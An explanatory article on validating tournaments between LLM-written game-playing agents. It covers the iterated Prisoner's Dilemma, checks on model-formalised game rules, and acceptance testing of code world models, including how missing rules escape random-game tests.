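# Tournaments between LLM-written agents: how to validate them and what their rankings show

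## How tournaments between machine-written agents work and what they are used to claim

A tournament between machine-written agents is a computer experiment in which programs written by large language models (LLMs) play a game against one another and a researcher ranks them by their scores. The game is usually a small mathematical model of conflict and cooperation, though some tournaments use poker, checkers or simulated tank combat. The LLM writes the program before play begins, and the program then chooses its moves without calling the LLM again. Such a program is a generated agent. Its generator consists of the LLM, the prompt and any procedure for repairing faulty code. Researchers use the rankings to compare strategies and the LLMs behind them, and sometimes to draw conclusions about how AI systems, or even people, deal with one another.

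### The game and its repetition

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of a set of players, the actions open to each player, and a rule that gives each player a number, called a payoff, for every combination of actions. A single choice of action is called a move. With two players and two actions each, the rule fits in one table, called the payoff matrix. The table below shows the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that most of these tournaments use. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

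| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection earns more either way, and the same holds for the column player, so two self-interested players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only combination of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

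In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds and add up their payoffs, so each can respond to what the other has done. A strategy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, after every possible history. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, can be stated in one line and written as a short program that covers every history. A lookup table for the same strategy would need 349,525 entries for a ten-round match, one for each history after which a player must choose.

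Repetition also changes which outcomes are equilibria. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then always defects. A player who keeps cooperating gets an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 immediately and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating yields at least as much when δ is at least one half, so this pair of strategies is then an equilibrium. It is no longer an equilibrium if both players know in advance which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod explains in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first move.

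Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the theory does not settle how anyone should play. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) asked experts in game theory to submit programs and ran a round robin, in which every program plays every other. Tit-for-tat won, and it won again in the 62-entrant sequel, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), though later reanalysis has tied its success to the design of the tournament. The format was easy to copy because all entrants face the same rules, an entry is just a program, and anyone can run the contest again with new entries. Language models can replace the invited experts without any other change to the format.

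### From a description to a ranking

Suppose a researcher starts with a paragraph of ordinary English describing two politicians who are running for the same office. Every week, each decides whether to campaign cleanly or attack the other. If both stay clean, each gains three points. If both attack, each gains one. If only one attacks, the attacker gains five and the other gains nothing.

This description must first be translated into executable code, a step called formalisation, or autoformalisation when a model does it. In *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios*, Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024) have a model write such rules in the logic programming language Prolog. The case of a clean candidate under attack would become a line like `payoff(clean, attack, 0, 5)`. In other projects, people supply the rules. For *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*,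 Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) ran their matches on an existing Python library named after Axelrod. The Axelrod documentation sets out the same 5, 3, 1, 0 game in *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*.

Next comes a strategy in words. Willis and colleagues told two models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about the game and asked each for a strategy with one of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative or neutral. For the election campaign, a cooperative answer might be: start clean, and after that do whatever the opponent did last week. A further call to a model turns the prose into code, here in Python:

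```python
def next_move(my_moves, their_moves):
    if not their_moves:
        return "clean"
    return their_moves[-1]
```

The list `their_moves` holds the opponent's past moves. It is empty in the first week, so the program stays clean. In every later week, the last line copies the opponent's most recent move.

Generated code must pass an acceptance test before it enters the tournament, and projects divide the testing differently between people and software. In the 2025 study, people checked the programs for safety. They fixed a bug by hand if the model's intention was clear, and otherwise deleted the strategy and generated a new one. A successor study, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), discarded any program that did not parse or that failed on a set of sample histories, and had the model translate the same prose again. It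 left strategic mistakes in place in order to study what the models produce.

The two studies therefore filtered for somewhat different things. Code has syntactic correctness if it parses, runtime correctness if it runs without failing, and semantic correctness if it behaves as described. If the last line of the program above used `my_moves[-1]`, the program would still parse and run, but it would repeat its own first move forever and never respond to an attack.

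No model or person makes any decisions during the matches. For example, the correct tit-for-tat program could play against two others, one that always attacks and one that always stays clean, with each pair playing for ten weeks. A round robin of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairings, so three agents need three matches. Tit-for-tat loses the first week to the attacker 0 to 5, then both attack for the remaining nine weeks and score one point each per week, so the attacker wins 14 to 9. Tit-for-tat and the clean campaigner score 30 points each. The attacker beats the clean campaigner 50 to 0.

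| Agent | Against always attack | Against tit-for-tat | Against always clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always attack | – | 14 | 50 | 64 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | – | 30 | 39 |
| Always clean | 0 | 30 | – | 30 |

Ranking the agents by total payoff puts always attack first. The researcher chose that measure, but could have counted matches won or fitted a rating such as Elo, which gives each agent a single number based on its match results.

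Some tournaments use the model again between matches. In *CodeClash*, by Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), each model can study the logs of earlier rounds and revise its code before each of 15 rounds. In the 2025 checkers experiment in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play*, the model receives the current opponents' code and writes several candidates to beat them. The candidate with the best win rate over 1,000 games joins the population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the programs can read each other's source code. These designs change what the generation process includes or what an agent can observe, but code still makes every move.

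### Why researchers ask for programs instead of moves

The alternative is live play, in which the model itself chooses each move. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), the model receives the earlier turns as chat messages and answers with cooperate or defect each round. Live play is simpler to set up and avoids the coding step and any errors it might introduce. Researchers still ask for programs for several reasons.

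One advantage, which Willis and colleagues considered key in 2025, is that a program exists before it acts, so its user can read it, test it and refuse to run it. In the 2026 study, Willis and colleagues tested each strategy by querying it on all 5,461 possible histories of opponents' play in a four-player, seven-round game. They repeated this 30 times because some programs choose at random. The same test in live play would require a model call for every answer.

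Programs also allow exact replay. With the same software and random seed, the same agents produce the same match, move for move. A second researcher can therefore rerun a match to check a surprising result, or change the payoffs while keeping the agents the same. A live model, by contrast, may answer the same prompt differently the second time, and its provider may withdraw it before anyone repeats the experiment.

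Large tournaments are cheaper to run when models write the agents beforehand, because moves don't need model calls. A single tournament in the 2025 study had 75 agents, which makes 2,775 pairings of 1,000 rounds, or 5.55 million moves, but it needed only a handful of model calls per agent. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), by comparison, reports almost 32,000 model decisions across seven live-play tournaments. By 2026 Willis and colleagues were generating 9,216 strategies in one to two days, and each of their three analyses then took a few hours on a server with 32 processors. They could simulate populations of 512 users, which would be very expensive if every move needed a call.

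The remaining reason is more open to dispute. Both Willis papers cite earlier work in which models choosing single moves failed to notice even that an opponent was copying them, and argue that a model reasons better about a whole strategy than about a long record of moves. That may have been truer of the models of 2023 and 2024 than of current ones. Writing code also adds a confound, since a weak score can come from clumsy programming as easily as from a bad plan. The 2025 study dealt with this by having ChatGPT-4o write the code for every strategy, including Claude's. In the 2026 study, each model coded its own strategies, but only after committing to a plan in prose, which the researchers expected to reduce but not eliminate the problem.

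The model also has to settle its strategy when it writes the program, which can then respond to its opponent only in ways its conditions anticipate. A model that writes a forgiving program might still retaliate when asked for one move at a time. A tournament of programs doesn't test this, which matters when the ranking is used to make claims about the model.

### Four claims that a ranking may support

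Researchers use rankings of this kind to support claims of very different reach:

1. This program beats those programs under these rules.
2. This generator writes stronger programs than that one.
3. This model behaves in this way when it acts in strategic settings.
4. People, firms or states would behave in this way.

When the evidence is a tournament of generated agents, each claim needs all the checks that the claim above it needs, and then more.

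The claim about programs applies only to the opponents and rules in the tournament. In the campaign example, always attack finished first with 64 points. When a second copy of tit-for-tat replaces the clean campaigner, the two copies finish with 39 points each and always attack drops to 28, although its code has not changed. A researcher who makes this kind of claim has to show that the rule code matches the intended game, that each agent's code carries out its strategy, and that the difference in scores is larger than chance would produce.

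A claim about a generator is about the model or person that writes the programs, rather than a single program. Yang and colleagues make such a claim when they turn match results into Elo ratings for eight models, from 1389 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 down to 952 for Qwen3 Coder. So does *ProxyWar* (2026), where DeepSeek-R1's programs won 39.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-Coder's 13.4%, although the two models may score about equally on conventional coding tests. The comparison can also include human authors. In the delivery-auction tournament of *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (2025), programs by graduate students took the top five places, and 33 of the 40 LLM-written programs lost to simple baselines. Because each program is only one of many its generator could have written, the researcher needs enough programs from each generator to know how much they vary. The researcher must also make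 sure that differences in prompts or repairs don't account for the differences between models.

Claims about a model's behaviour concern whether it tends to cooperate, retaliate or exploit, and how well it reasons about an opponent. In their 2025 paper, Willis and colleagues concluded that different models have distinct biases, and suggested that a tendency to cooperate might come from the training that aligns models with human values. The 2026 paper is about AI assistants acting for users who share a limited resource. Some tournaments are designed to support claims about behaviour by having the models play each other directly. *GENSTRAT* (2026), for example, ranks twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on strategic reasoning across 50 games. When the models write agents instead, the researcher must first show that the tendency seen in the code also appears under other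 prompts and in other games, and that the model shows it when making the decisions itself.

Axelrod extended his conclusions to people and states. He wrote that many of the most important problems between nations take the form of an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, so the advice that suits its players might also suit national leaders: avoid envy, never defect first, answer in kind, and do not be too clever. He also cited the First World War, where soldiers in opposing trenches often held their fire as long as the other side did the same. When the players are language models, researchers must also test whether the models behave like the people they are supposed to represent. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares LLM agents with the human participants in a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment on a network, and finds that the agents can match people's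 behavior at the group level without matching it at the individual level. A claim about people therefore needs data on what people did in the same situation, individually as well as on average, and a claim about firms or states needs data on firms or states.

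## Checking that the formal rules describe the intended game

A mistake in the rule code affects every match. If the code awards five points to the wrong player, even a correctly written tit-for-tat agent will get the wrong score, and so will its opponents. The matches still run and the totals still look plausible, so the researcher may never notice. In 2024 Mensfelt and colleagues measured how often models make such mistakes. Their framework, GAMA (Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization), checks the Prolog rules a model writes in three ways.

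### How GAMA writes and checks the rules

Each prompt contains one worked example, which is a description of the Prisoner's Dilemma in English together with the Prolog code for it. The prompt also contains general rules that apply to any game, and the new description. Under the general rules, a game begins in an initial situation, accepts one legal move after another and stops in a final situation. The model writes only what is particular to the new game. For the election campaign, part of its answer could look like this:

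```prolog
payoff(clean, clean, 3, 3).
payoff(clean, attack, 0, 5).
payoff(attack, clean, 5, 0).
payoff(attack, attack, 1, 1).

legal(move(P, M), S) :-
    possible(move(P, M), S),
    holds(control(P), S).

abnormal(control(P), move(P, M), S).
```

The first four lines are the payoff matrix. The `legal` rule lets player P make move M in situation S if that move exists in the game and P still has control, meaning the right to move. The last line takes control away from P after a move, so no player can move twice in a round.

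In an earlier version of the system, GPT-4o produced useless code without the worked example. When Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024) gave it only the general rules, in *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, the resulting code let a suspect move at any time and treated every state as final.

GAMA checks the syntax of the model's code by loading it into a Prolog solver. If the solver reports an error, GAMA gives the model the faulty line, the error message and instructions for fixing it, and the model tries again, up to five attempts in all. The errors at this stage are trivial, such as a comment marker from another programming language.

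To test runtime correctness, GAMA gives the rules to an agent, which plays four rounds against a clone of itself with the opposite strategy. This produces all four combinations of moves. For instance, if tit-for-tat meets a clone that always reverses its opponent's last move, and both play "clean" first, the rounds go clean–clean, clean–attack, attack–attack and attack–clean. When the test fails, the usual cause is a missing rule, most often one that the solver needs to calculate payoffs and doesn't look up until play reaches that point.

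If the description of a game gives numerical payoffs, GAMA tests semantic correctness by comparing the payoffs in the code with the expected ones. Otherwise, it checks only that the payoffs satisfy the inequalities that define the intended game. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, let T be the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating against a defector. The code passes if both players face the same payoffs and T > R > P > S.

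### What the 2024 models got wrong

Mensfelt and colleagues used 110 descriptions, half of them with numerical payoffs, of five games in which two players each choose between two moves. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma; Hawk-Dove, where mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both players; Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is the best; Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to agree but prefer different agreements; and Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Most descriptions replaced the textbook story with one about business, politics or family life. Five agents translated each description with each of two models, so every total in the table is based on about 275 programs.

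| Semantically correct rules (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, numbers given | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no numbers | GPT-4o, numbers given | GPT-4o, no numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 89.1 | 64.0 | 85.5 | 73.7 |
| Hawk-Dove | 96.4 | 77.8 | 89.1 | 67.8 |
| Stag Hunt | 87.3 | 83.1 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 89.1 | 82.1 | 79.7 | 93.2 |
| Matching Pennies | 68.5 | 34.2 | 90.9 | 30.2 |
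| All five games | 86 | 67 | 86 | 68 |

Claude's code always loaded at the first attempt, and GPT-4o's loaded in about 97% of cases. When the descriptions contained numbers, 88% of Claude's programs and 90% of GPT-4o's ran, and 86% of each were right, so most of the failures were crashes. Without numbers, 91% of GPT-4o's programs ran, but only 68% were right. Nearly a quarter of them therefore implemented the wrong game but would still have qualified for a tournament that tested only whether the code runs.

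Matching Pennies descriptions without numbers produced far worse results than any others. Mensfelt and colleagues suggest that some of them included who wins but left out that the other player loses, which the game requires. Suppose the only payoff described is a bonus for the first player when both choose the same colour. A model may then write payoffs of 1 and 0 for a match and 0 and 0 for a mismatch. This is a defensible reading of the text, but it isn't Matching Pennies, because the second player has no reason to avoid a match. GPT-4o scored 91% on the same game with numbers, which supports this explanation because the model could write the rules when the description contained them.

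The 30% figure therefore reflects both bad translations and incomplete descriptions. GPT-4o had also written most of the unusual descriptions in the original dataset, starting from one scenario per game that the researchers supplied, so it may have introduced some of the gaps itself. In the earlier study, Mensfelt and colleagues read the translations by hand and excluded five incomplete or ambiguous descriptions from the scoring. GPT-4o correctly translated 83% of the remaining unusual descriptions without numbers.

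Using a different standard of correctness can change the figure even more. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, took the 112 descriptions from the earlier study, which included two games of other kinds, and got a correct translation of every one, 102 at the first attempt and 10 at the second. But they judged by hand whether each translation was consistent with its text, and accepted any payoffs that the text allowed. They also stopped at the first correct answer, which a researcher with a new game can't do without already knowing what a correct answer looks like.

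### Payoff errors and the checks that miss them

Suppose a model swaps the payoffs of the two mixed outcomes, so that a clean campaigner under attack gets 5 and the attacker gets 0. Each player's payoffs over the four outcomes still add up to 9, as in the correct game. GAMA can select agents by whether their total payoff matches a target, and that test alone would accept this matrix. In the rule experiments, Mensfelt and colleagues also compared individual payoffs. That comparison would catch the error, because the code has 5, 0 for (clean, attack) where the description has 0, 5.

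The swap also removes the dilemma, because staying clean now always scores more than attacking. Against a clean opponent it earns 3 while attacking earns 0, and against an attacker it earns 5 while attacking earns 1. A program that always stays clean can never finish a match behind its opponent. Cooperation's victory in a tournament under these rules would look impressive but be meaningless, since programs would have no reason to attack.

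The swapped matrix would fail GAMA's inequalities, because T is now 0 and S is 5. But the inequalities test only the order of the payoffs, and the sizes matter too. A matrix with T = 10, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 passes, even though it rewards two players more for taking turns attacking each other than for cooperating. Taking turns gives each player 10 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 5, while steady cooperation gives 3. With T = 5, taking turns gives an average of only 2.5. Axelrod's definition of the dilemma excludes the new matrix because it also requires R to be larger than the average of T and S. The published GAMA check omits this condition.

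Cooperation also becomes harder to sustain. If both players answer a defection by defecting forever, the chance δ of another round must satisfy

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This threshold is 0.50 for the usual payoffs and 7/9, or about 0.78, for the new ones. Cooperation under the new payoffs therefore requires a much higher chance that the game will continue.

Both changes affect the ranking. When tit-for-tat meets a version of itself that attacks in the first week, the two take turns attacking for the rest of the match. This is worse for both than never attacking under the usual payoffs, but it is the best arrangement available under the new ones. In the earlier tournament with two copies of tit-for-tat, setting T to 10 raises always attack's score from 28 points to 38, one point behind each copy.

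A full check of how both players rank the outcomes can identify which of 144 games is being played, but not the sizes of the payoffs. Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways without ties, which makes 576 pairs of rankings. Matrices that differ only in the names of the moves describe the same game, which leaves the 144 games that *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) uses as its classification. If a description has no numbers, the researcher has to choose some. It would be sensible to run the tournament under several choices that fit the text and check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

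The names of the moves are another weak point. GAMA doesn't prescribe them, so the Prisoner's Dilemma check accepts any assignment of names to "cooperate" and "defect" that makes the inequalities true. For example, the code might give each player 3 for mutual attack, each player 1 for mutual clean campaigning, and 5 to a clean campaigner facing an attacker. It would pass the check with `attack` as the cooperative move. The payoffs do form a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a strategy written as "always stay clean" would always defect.

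### Games in which players move in turn

A payoff matrix is enough to describe a game in which both players choose once and at the same time. If they move in turn, or learn things along the way, the rules need a fuller description called the extensive form. This is a tree in which each branching point belongs to one player or to chance, and each end point has a payoff for each player. Information sets group the points that a player cannot tell apart when choosing.

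Grouping branching points into the wrong information sets can change who wins. In the game tree for Matching Pennies, the first player chooses heads or tails, then the second player chooses, which leads to four end points. Because the players are supposed to choose simultaneously, the second player's two branching points must belong to one information set. If a translation leaves them separate, the second player can see the first choice, pick the other side and win every time, whereas correct play of the intended game gives each player even odds. Even comparing the outcomes wouldn't reveal this error, because the payoffs at all four end points are still correct.

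Deng and colleagues found that models identify a game's information sets poorly unless they do so in a separate step. Their system, GameInterpreter, first prompts the model to find the information sets and explain its reasoning. The model then writes code for the whole tree using pygambit, the Python interface to the game theory software Gambit, and is given any error messages so that it can correct the code. They tested the system on 18 games, from tic-tac-toe positions to a small form of poker with 25 decision points, and compared each tree with its description by hand.

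With the first step, GPT-4o correctly translated all 11 games with hidden information in at least one of five tries, compared with only 2 without it. But it translated only 4 of those 11 correctly in all five tries, compared with all 7 of the games without hidden information. A researcher who generates a single translation needs the stricter figure, which is 11 of 18 games translated correctly in every try.

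Checking by hand is slow, and many different game trees can correctly represent the same description. In a simultaneous game, for example, the tree can place either player first, as long as the information sets hide that player's choice from the other. Deng and colleagues therefore propose automatic checks that compare two versions of a game, either by features such as the number of players, the possible outcomes and the information sets, or by how the available strategies rank in each version. They add that such checks could introduce new errors.

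*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this check. For each game, a frontier model reads the rules and writes about five short playthroughs, including wins, draws and illegal moves, which the generated code has to reproduce. For games with hidden information, the code must also construct a complete game history that fits what one player has seen. The playthroughs test whether the code matches the meaning of the rules, but a model wrote them too, so they can contain the same misreading as the code. Games with hidden information remained harder than other games for the small model that the group trained.

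### Results with models of 2026

The GAMA figures are for models that are now two years old. Evidence on newer models is mixed, mostly because researchers have given them different tasks.

The better results come from famous games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) had a model write C++ code for 38 known games, including chess, Go and backgammon, from the text of their Wikipedia rules. The model could use compiler errors to repair the code up to 100 times. The researchers then compared the legal moves with those of human-written versions in every position that came up in 10,000 simulated games, and checked how games ended and whether payoffs were symmetrical where they should be. All 38 games passed, and the paper took this as validation for 360 newly invented games as well. That is a bigger step than it looks, because rules and programs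 for games like chess are all over the internet, so a model can fill gaps in the text from memory, which it can't do for an invented game.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to formalise nine small games, three times each. Each formalisation had to list the players, states, actions, probabilities and what each player observes. Of the 135 formalisations, 134 passed a strict test of whether they were executable and internally consistent, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' own version.

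Most of the differences were additions. Claude Opus 5 expanded one compact game to 101 states and invented four bid levels for it, although the researchers' criteria ruled out invented bids. Extra bids give the players strategies that the original game doesn't have. All 135 results still passed an automatic checklist of required and forbidden elements.

The four out of five translations that failed to match weren't necessarily all wrong, because the comparison also penalises a version that splits a step more finely without changing the game. It lowered the scores of three of the researchers' own ten handmade test cases for this reason. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model, produced the most exact matches (9 of 27) and Claude Opus 5 the fewest (1 of 27), which suggests that the score depends as much on plainness as on faithfulness. The researchers had also switched off the models' reasoning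 and counted only first attempts. Still, the invented bids are a real error, which a current model made in code that ran perfectly. Results also still vary between attempts. When the researchers ran the same prompt three times, only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and game matched the reference every time.

### A procedure for checking the rules

No single check covers all the errors above. The table shows what happens to four of them when the intended game is the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

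| Error in the code | Sum of payoffs | Order of payoffs | Single-round equilibrium | Every outcome compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of the mixed outcomes swapped | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| T is 10 instead of 5 | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Names of the two moves exchanged | Misses it | Misses it if names are free | Catches it | Catches it |
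| Second player sees the first player's move | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Comparing every outcome comes first because it catches the most errors and takes almost no effort in a small game. A Prolog query or a short loop prints each combination of moves, by name, with both payoffs, and the researcher compares this list with the description. Payoffs alone don't define the game, so the list should also include who moves when, what each player has seen by then and how the game ends. These details would reveal the error in the last row.

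Next, the researcher solves the game and checks whether the equilibria are the expected ones. This helps most when the description has no numbers, because the researcher then has no correct payoffs to compare with. The swapped matrix is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, since its only single-round equilibrium is mutual cooperation. For a repeated game, the check should include the payoff from taking turns and the threshold for δ, since raising T from 5 to 10 changes both but not the single-round equilibrium. Gambit can compute equilibria for small game trees. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this check does not detect a missing information set, because the second player does best by defecting whether or not the first move is visible.

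A second translation, made independently from the same text, can reveal errors that the researcher didn't think to test for. The best evidence for this comes from *GENSTRAT*, in which a model from another family rebuilt each of the 50 card games from the rulebook alone, and the researchers compared the rebuilt game with the original. To test the method, they planted rule changes in ten games. The comparison flagged 66 of the 68 cases in which a change affected play, and none of the cases in which a change only reworded the text or split a step in two.

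On the 50 unaltered games, the comparison raised 82 flags, most of them caused by mistakes in the rebuilt version. Someone has to sort through the flags, and the researchers did this by replaying the disputed matches. The method also has a limit that planted errors can't reveal. When a description leaves something out, two models may fill the gap in the same way and agree on a game that nobody intended. Using models from different families reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

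Disagreement is useful even when neither version is clearly wrong, because it shows where the text is ambiguous. Djaffal and colleagues found that their results varied more between games than between models, and took this as a sign that some descriptions allow several reasonable formalisations. A person should read those descriptions, knowing exactly where the versions disagree. General proofreading is less dependable. *GENSTRAT* had eight models and its own human authors compare all 50 rulebooks with the game code. They found no fault in the code, but later checks found a bug that had affected about 1% of matches.

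The reader then decides what the description was meant to say, and either rewrites the text or records the chosen interpretation. If someone else wrote the description, the reader should ask that person. The published count should include any description that the researcher drops as too ambiguous, since leaving it out makes the translator look more accurate. All of this should happen before the first match, while nobody knows which interpretation would favour which agent.

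## Testing rule code when a game is too large to check in full

A researcher can check all four outcomes of a payoff matrix against its description, but a board or card game may have millions of positions, so researchers usually test its rule code on a sample of play. The code passes if it gives the right result after every move in the sample, but it could still be wrong elsewhere. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from work on code world models, which are game simulators that a language model writes as ordinary programs.

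### Code world models and their acceptance test

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and the records of five games between players who moved at random. The model then had to write the game in Python, in the format of OpenSpiel, a standard library of games. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, used a smaller interface with the same core:

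```python
initial_state()              # the starting position
legal_actions(state)         # the moves available
apply_action(state, action)  # the position after a move
is_terminal(state)           # whether the game is over
returns(state)               # each player's payoff at the end
```

Games with hidden information need additional functions. One returns what a given player can observe, and another infers from those observations which positions the player might be in.

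Once the simulator exists, a conventional planning program can use it to look ahead. Both studies used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and picks the most promising move.

The acceptance test turns every recorded move into a set of small checks. Given the same position and move, the simulator must run without crashing and produce the same next position, legal moves, observations and payoffs as the real game. When a check fails, the model gets the error message and revises its code. This continues until the simulator passes every check or the model reaches its call limit, which was 500 in the 2025 study.

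Lehrach and colleagues then tested the finished simulators on 10,000 new moves from 100 games, in which each player was either random or a competent planner using the true rules. The simulators for all five games without hidden information had passed the acceptance test. On the new moves, four of them were still perfect and the backgammon simulator was 99.93% accurate. Among the games with hidden information, the simulators for Bargaining, Leduc poker and an invented game called Hand of War had also passed at 100%, but their accuracy fell to between 98.1% and 99.8% on new moves. The gin rummy simulators never passed, and still failed roughly a fifth of the checks after 500 calls. A simulator can therefore pass a test on five played games and still contain errors. The percentages don't show how much those errors matter, because they count an error in a routine move and an error in deciding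 the winner equally.

### A missing rule that random play seldom reaches

Aguilar Martín asked whether a simulator that passes such a test is good enough to plan with. Models of the GPT-5.4 family wrote the simulators, and the test sample was about 40 random games.

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check in full. Aguilar Martín compared a simulator that had passed the test with the true game in all 5,478 states that players can reach from the empty board. The next positions, endings and payoffs all matched, as did the legal moves in every unfinished game. The only differences were in 880 finished positions, where the simulator still listed legal moves that a planner would never use. In larger games with complete rules, simulators either failed the test or, as far as sampling could show, agreed with the true game in almost every position the planner reached.

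The next game was a chess-like contest on a 5×5 board, with infantry, cavalry and a general on each side. A player wins by capturing the opposing general, and play stops after 100 moves. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are still alive at that point. Random players usually lose a general long before then, so the tiebreak decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%). Competent players reach the limit much more often, in 43% of games by one measurement and 27.5% by another.

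A simulator without the tiebreak scores all of these games as draws. It passes the acceptance test at 100% as long as no sample game ends in a tiebreak win, and it is right in more than 98% of the positions that its planner visits. To measure how much the omission weakens play, Aguilar Martín had a planner with a hand-written simulator of this kind play the same planner with the true rules. The planner without the tiebreak won 40.4% of 2,400 games, counting a draw as half a win. When both planners had the true rules, the figure was 49.5%. The difference is 9.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.5 to 11.7.

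A replication ran the whole process from text to play. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 simulators from a description that omitted the tiebreak, and nine passed the test. None of the samples used to test those nine contained a game decided by the tiebreak. Ten of the other simulators failed because their samples contained such a game and they scored it as a draw, and the last failed for an unrelated reason. Planners using the nine that passed won 34.5% of their games, 15.4 percentage points below the fair baseline for the same runs. This loss is larger than in the first experiment, probably because the model's code had other flaws.

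When the model had the complete rules, all 20 simulators passed, and their planners lost only 2.4 points. Most of the damage therefore came from one sentence missing from the description.

### How many random games are enough

Let *r* be the chance that one random game triggers the missing rule. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − *r*, so the chance that *N* independent games all miss the rule is (1 − *r*)^*N*. The play cost is the drop in win rate when a simulator without the rule gets through. Multiplying the two gives

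expected harm = play cost × (1 − *r*)^*N*.

In the 5×5 game, *r* is 0.0253. The table uses the play cost of 9.1 points from the hand-written simulator.

| Random games in the test | Chance that all of them miss the rule | Expected loss in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 8.0 points |
| 40 | 36% | 3.3 points |
| 117 | 5% | 0.5 points |
| 180 | 1% | 0.1 points |

The first row shows the number of games Lehrach and colleagues used to build and test their simulators. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3/*r* games to reduce the chance of a miss to 5%.

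Most rules are easier to catch than this one. Aguilar Martín tried several extra rules in Connect Four, and every rule that strongly affected competent play also decided at least 12% of random games. A test of forty random games would miss such a rule less than 1% of the time. Random testing is more likely to miss rules that good players trigger often and random players seldom trigger. Such rules are most likely in long games that a careless player loses early.

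Treating the play cost as a fixed number in the formula was a reasonable approximation here. When the move limit rose from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached the limit fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of competent games that reached it stayed between 18% and 28%. The rule therefore became much harder to find by random testing but remained about as relevant to good play. The play cost could vary more in another game or with a stronger planner.

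A bigger practical difficulty is that a researcher can't measure *r* for a rule that nobody knows is missing. But if the finished code agrees with the true game in *N* new random games, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*N* of random games would expose an error, or 1.7% for 180 games. The games must be new, because retesting revised code on the same 40 games leaves *N* at 40. The bound applies only to random games, so an error that rarely appears in them can still affect a large share of games between competent players.

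The formula also assumes that a model will include any rule that appears in the sample. Aguilar Martín's repair attempts suggest this is too optimistic.

### Why more examples did not repair the omission

If no sample game triggers the tiebreak, simulators with and without it give identical results on the sample, so no learner could choose between them from those games alone.

The models also failed to learn the rule from samples that contained it. Aguilar Martín gave them 54 positions from real play in which the tiebreak mattered, and 12 rounds of revision. Accuracy stayed at 95.9%, and the code still had no tiebreak. Results got worse with a set of 120 artificial positions, as the larger model damaged code that had been correct and its accuracy fell to 0.4%. In another 120 runs, with initial samples of 40 to 200 games and new games at each revision, no simulator acquired the rule.

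The feedback could have been partly to blame, since it at first left out the results the simulator should have produced. Aguilar Martín found and fixed this, but all 12 simulators in the repeated experiment still lacked the tiebreak. When given the complete rules, the model wrote the tiebreak correctly on its first attempt.

The models seem to have treated the text as the authority and the games as illustrations of it. In one run, Claude Sonnet looked at the mismatches and concluded that its draw at the move limit "already matched the specification". That reading is understandable when the prompt contains the official rules. The finding comes mostly from GPT-5.4, with a handful of runs on two other model families, and stronger models may well infer the missing rule.

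A simulator that gets stuck just below 100% on its tests is a sign that the description is incomplete. The failing tests show where to look, and the researcher can then add the missing sentence.

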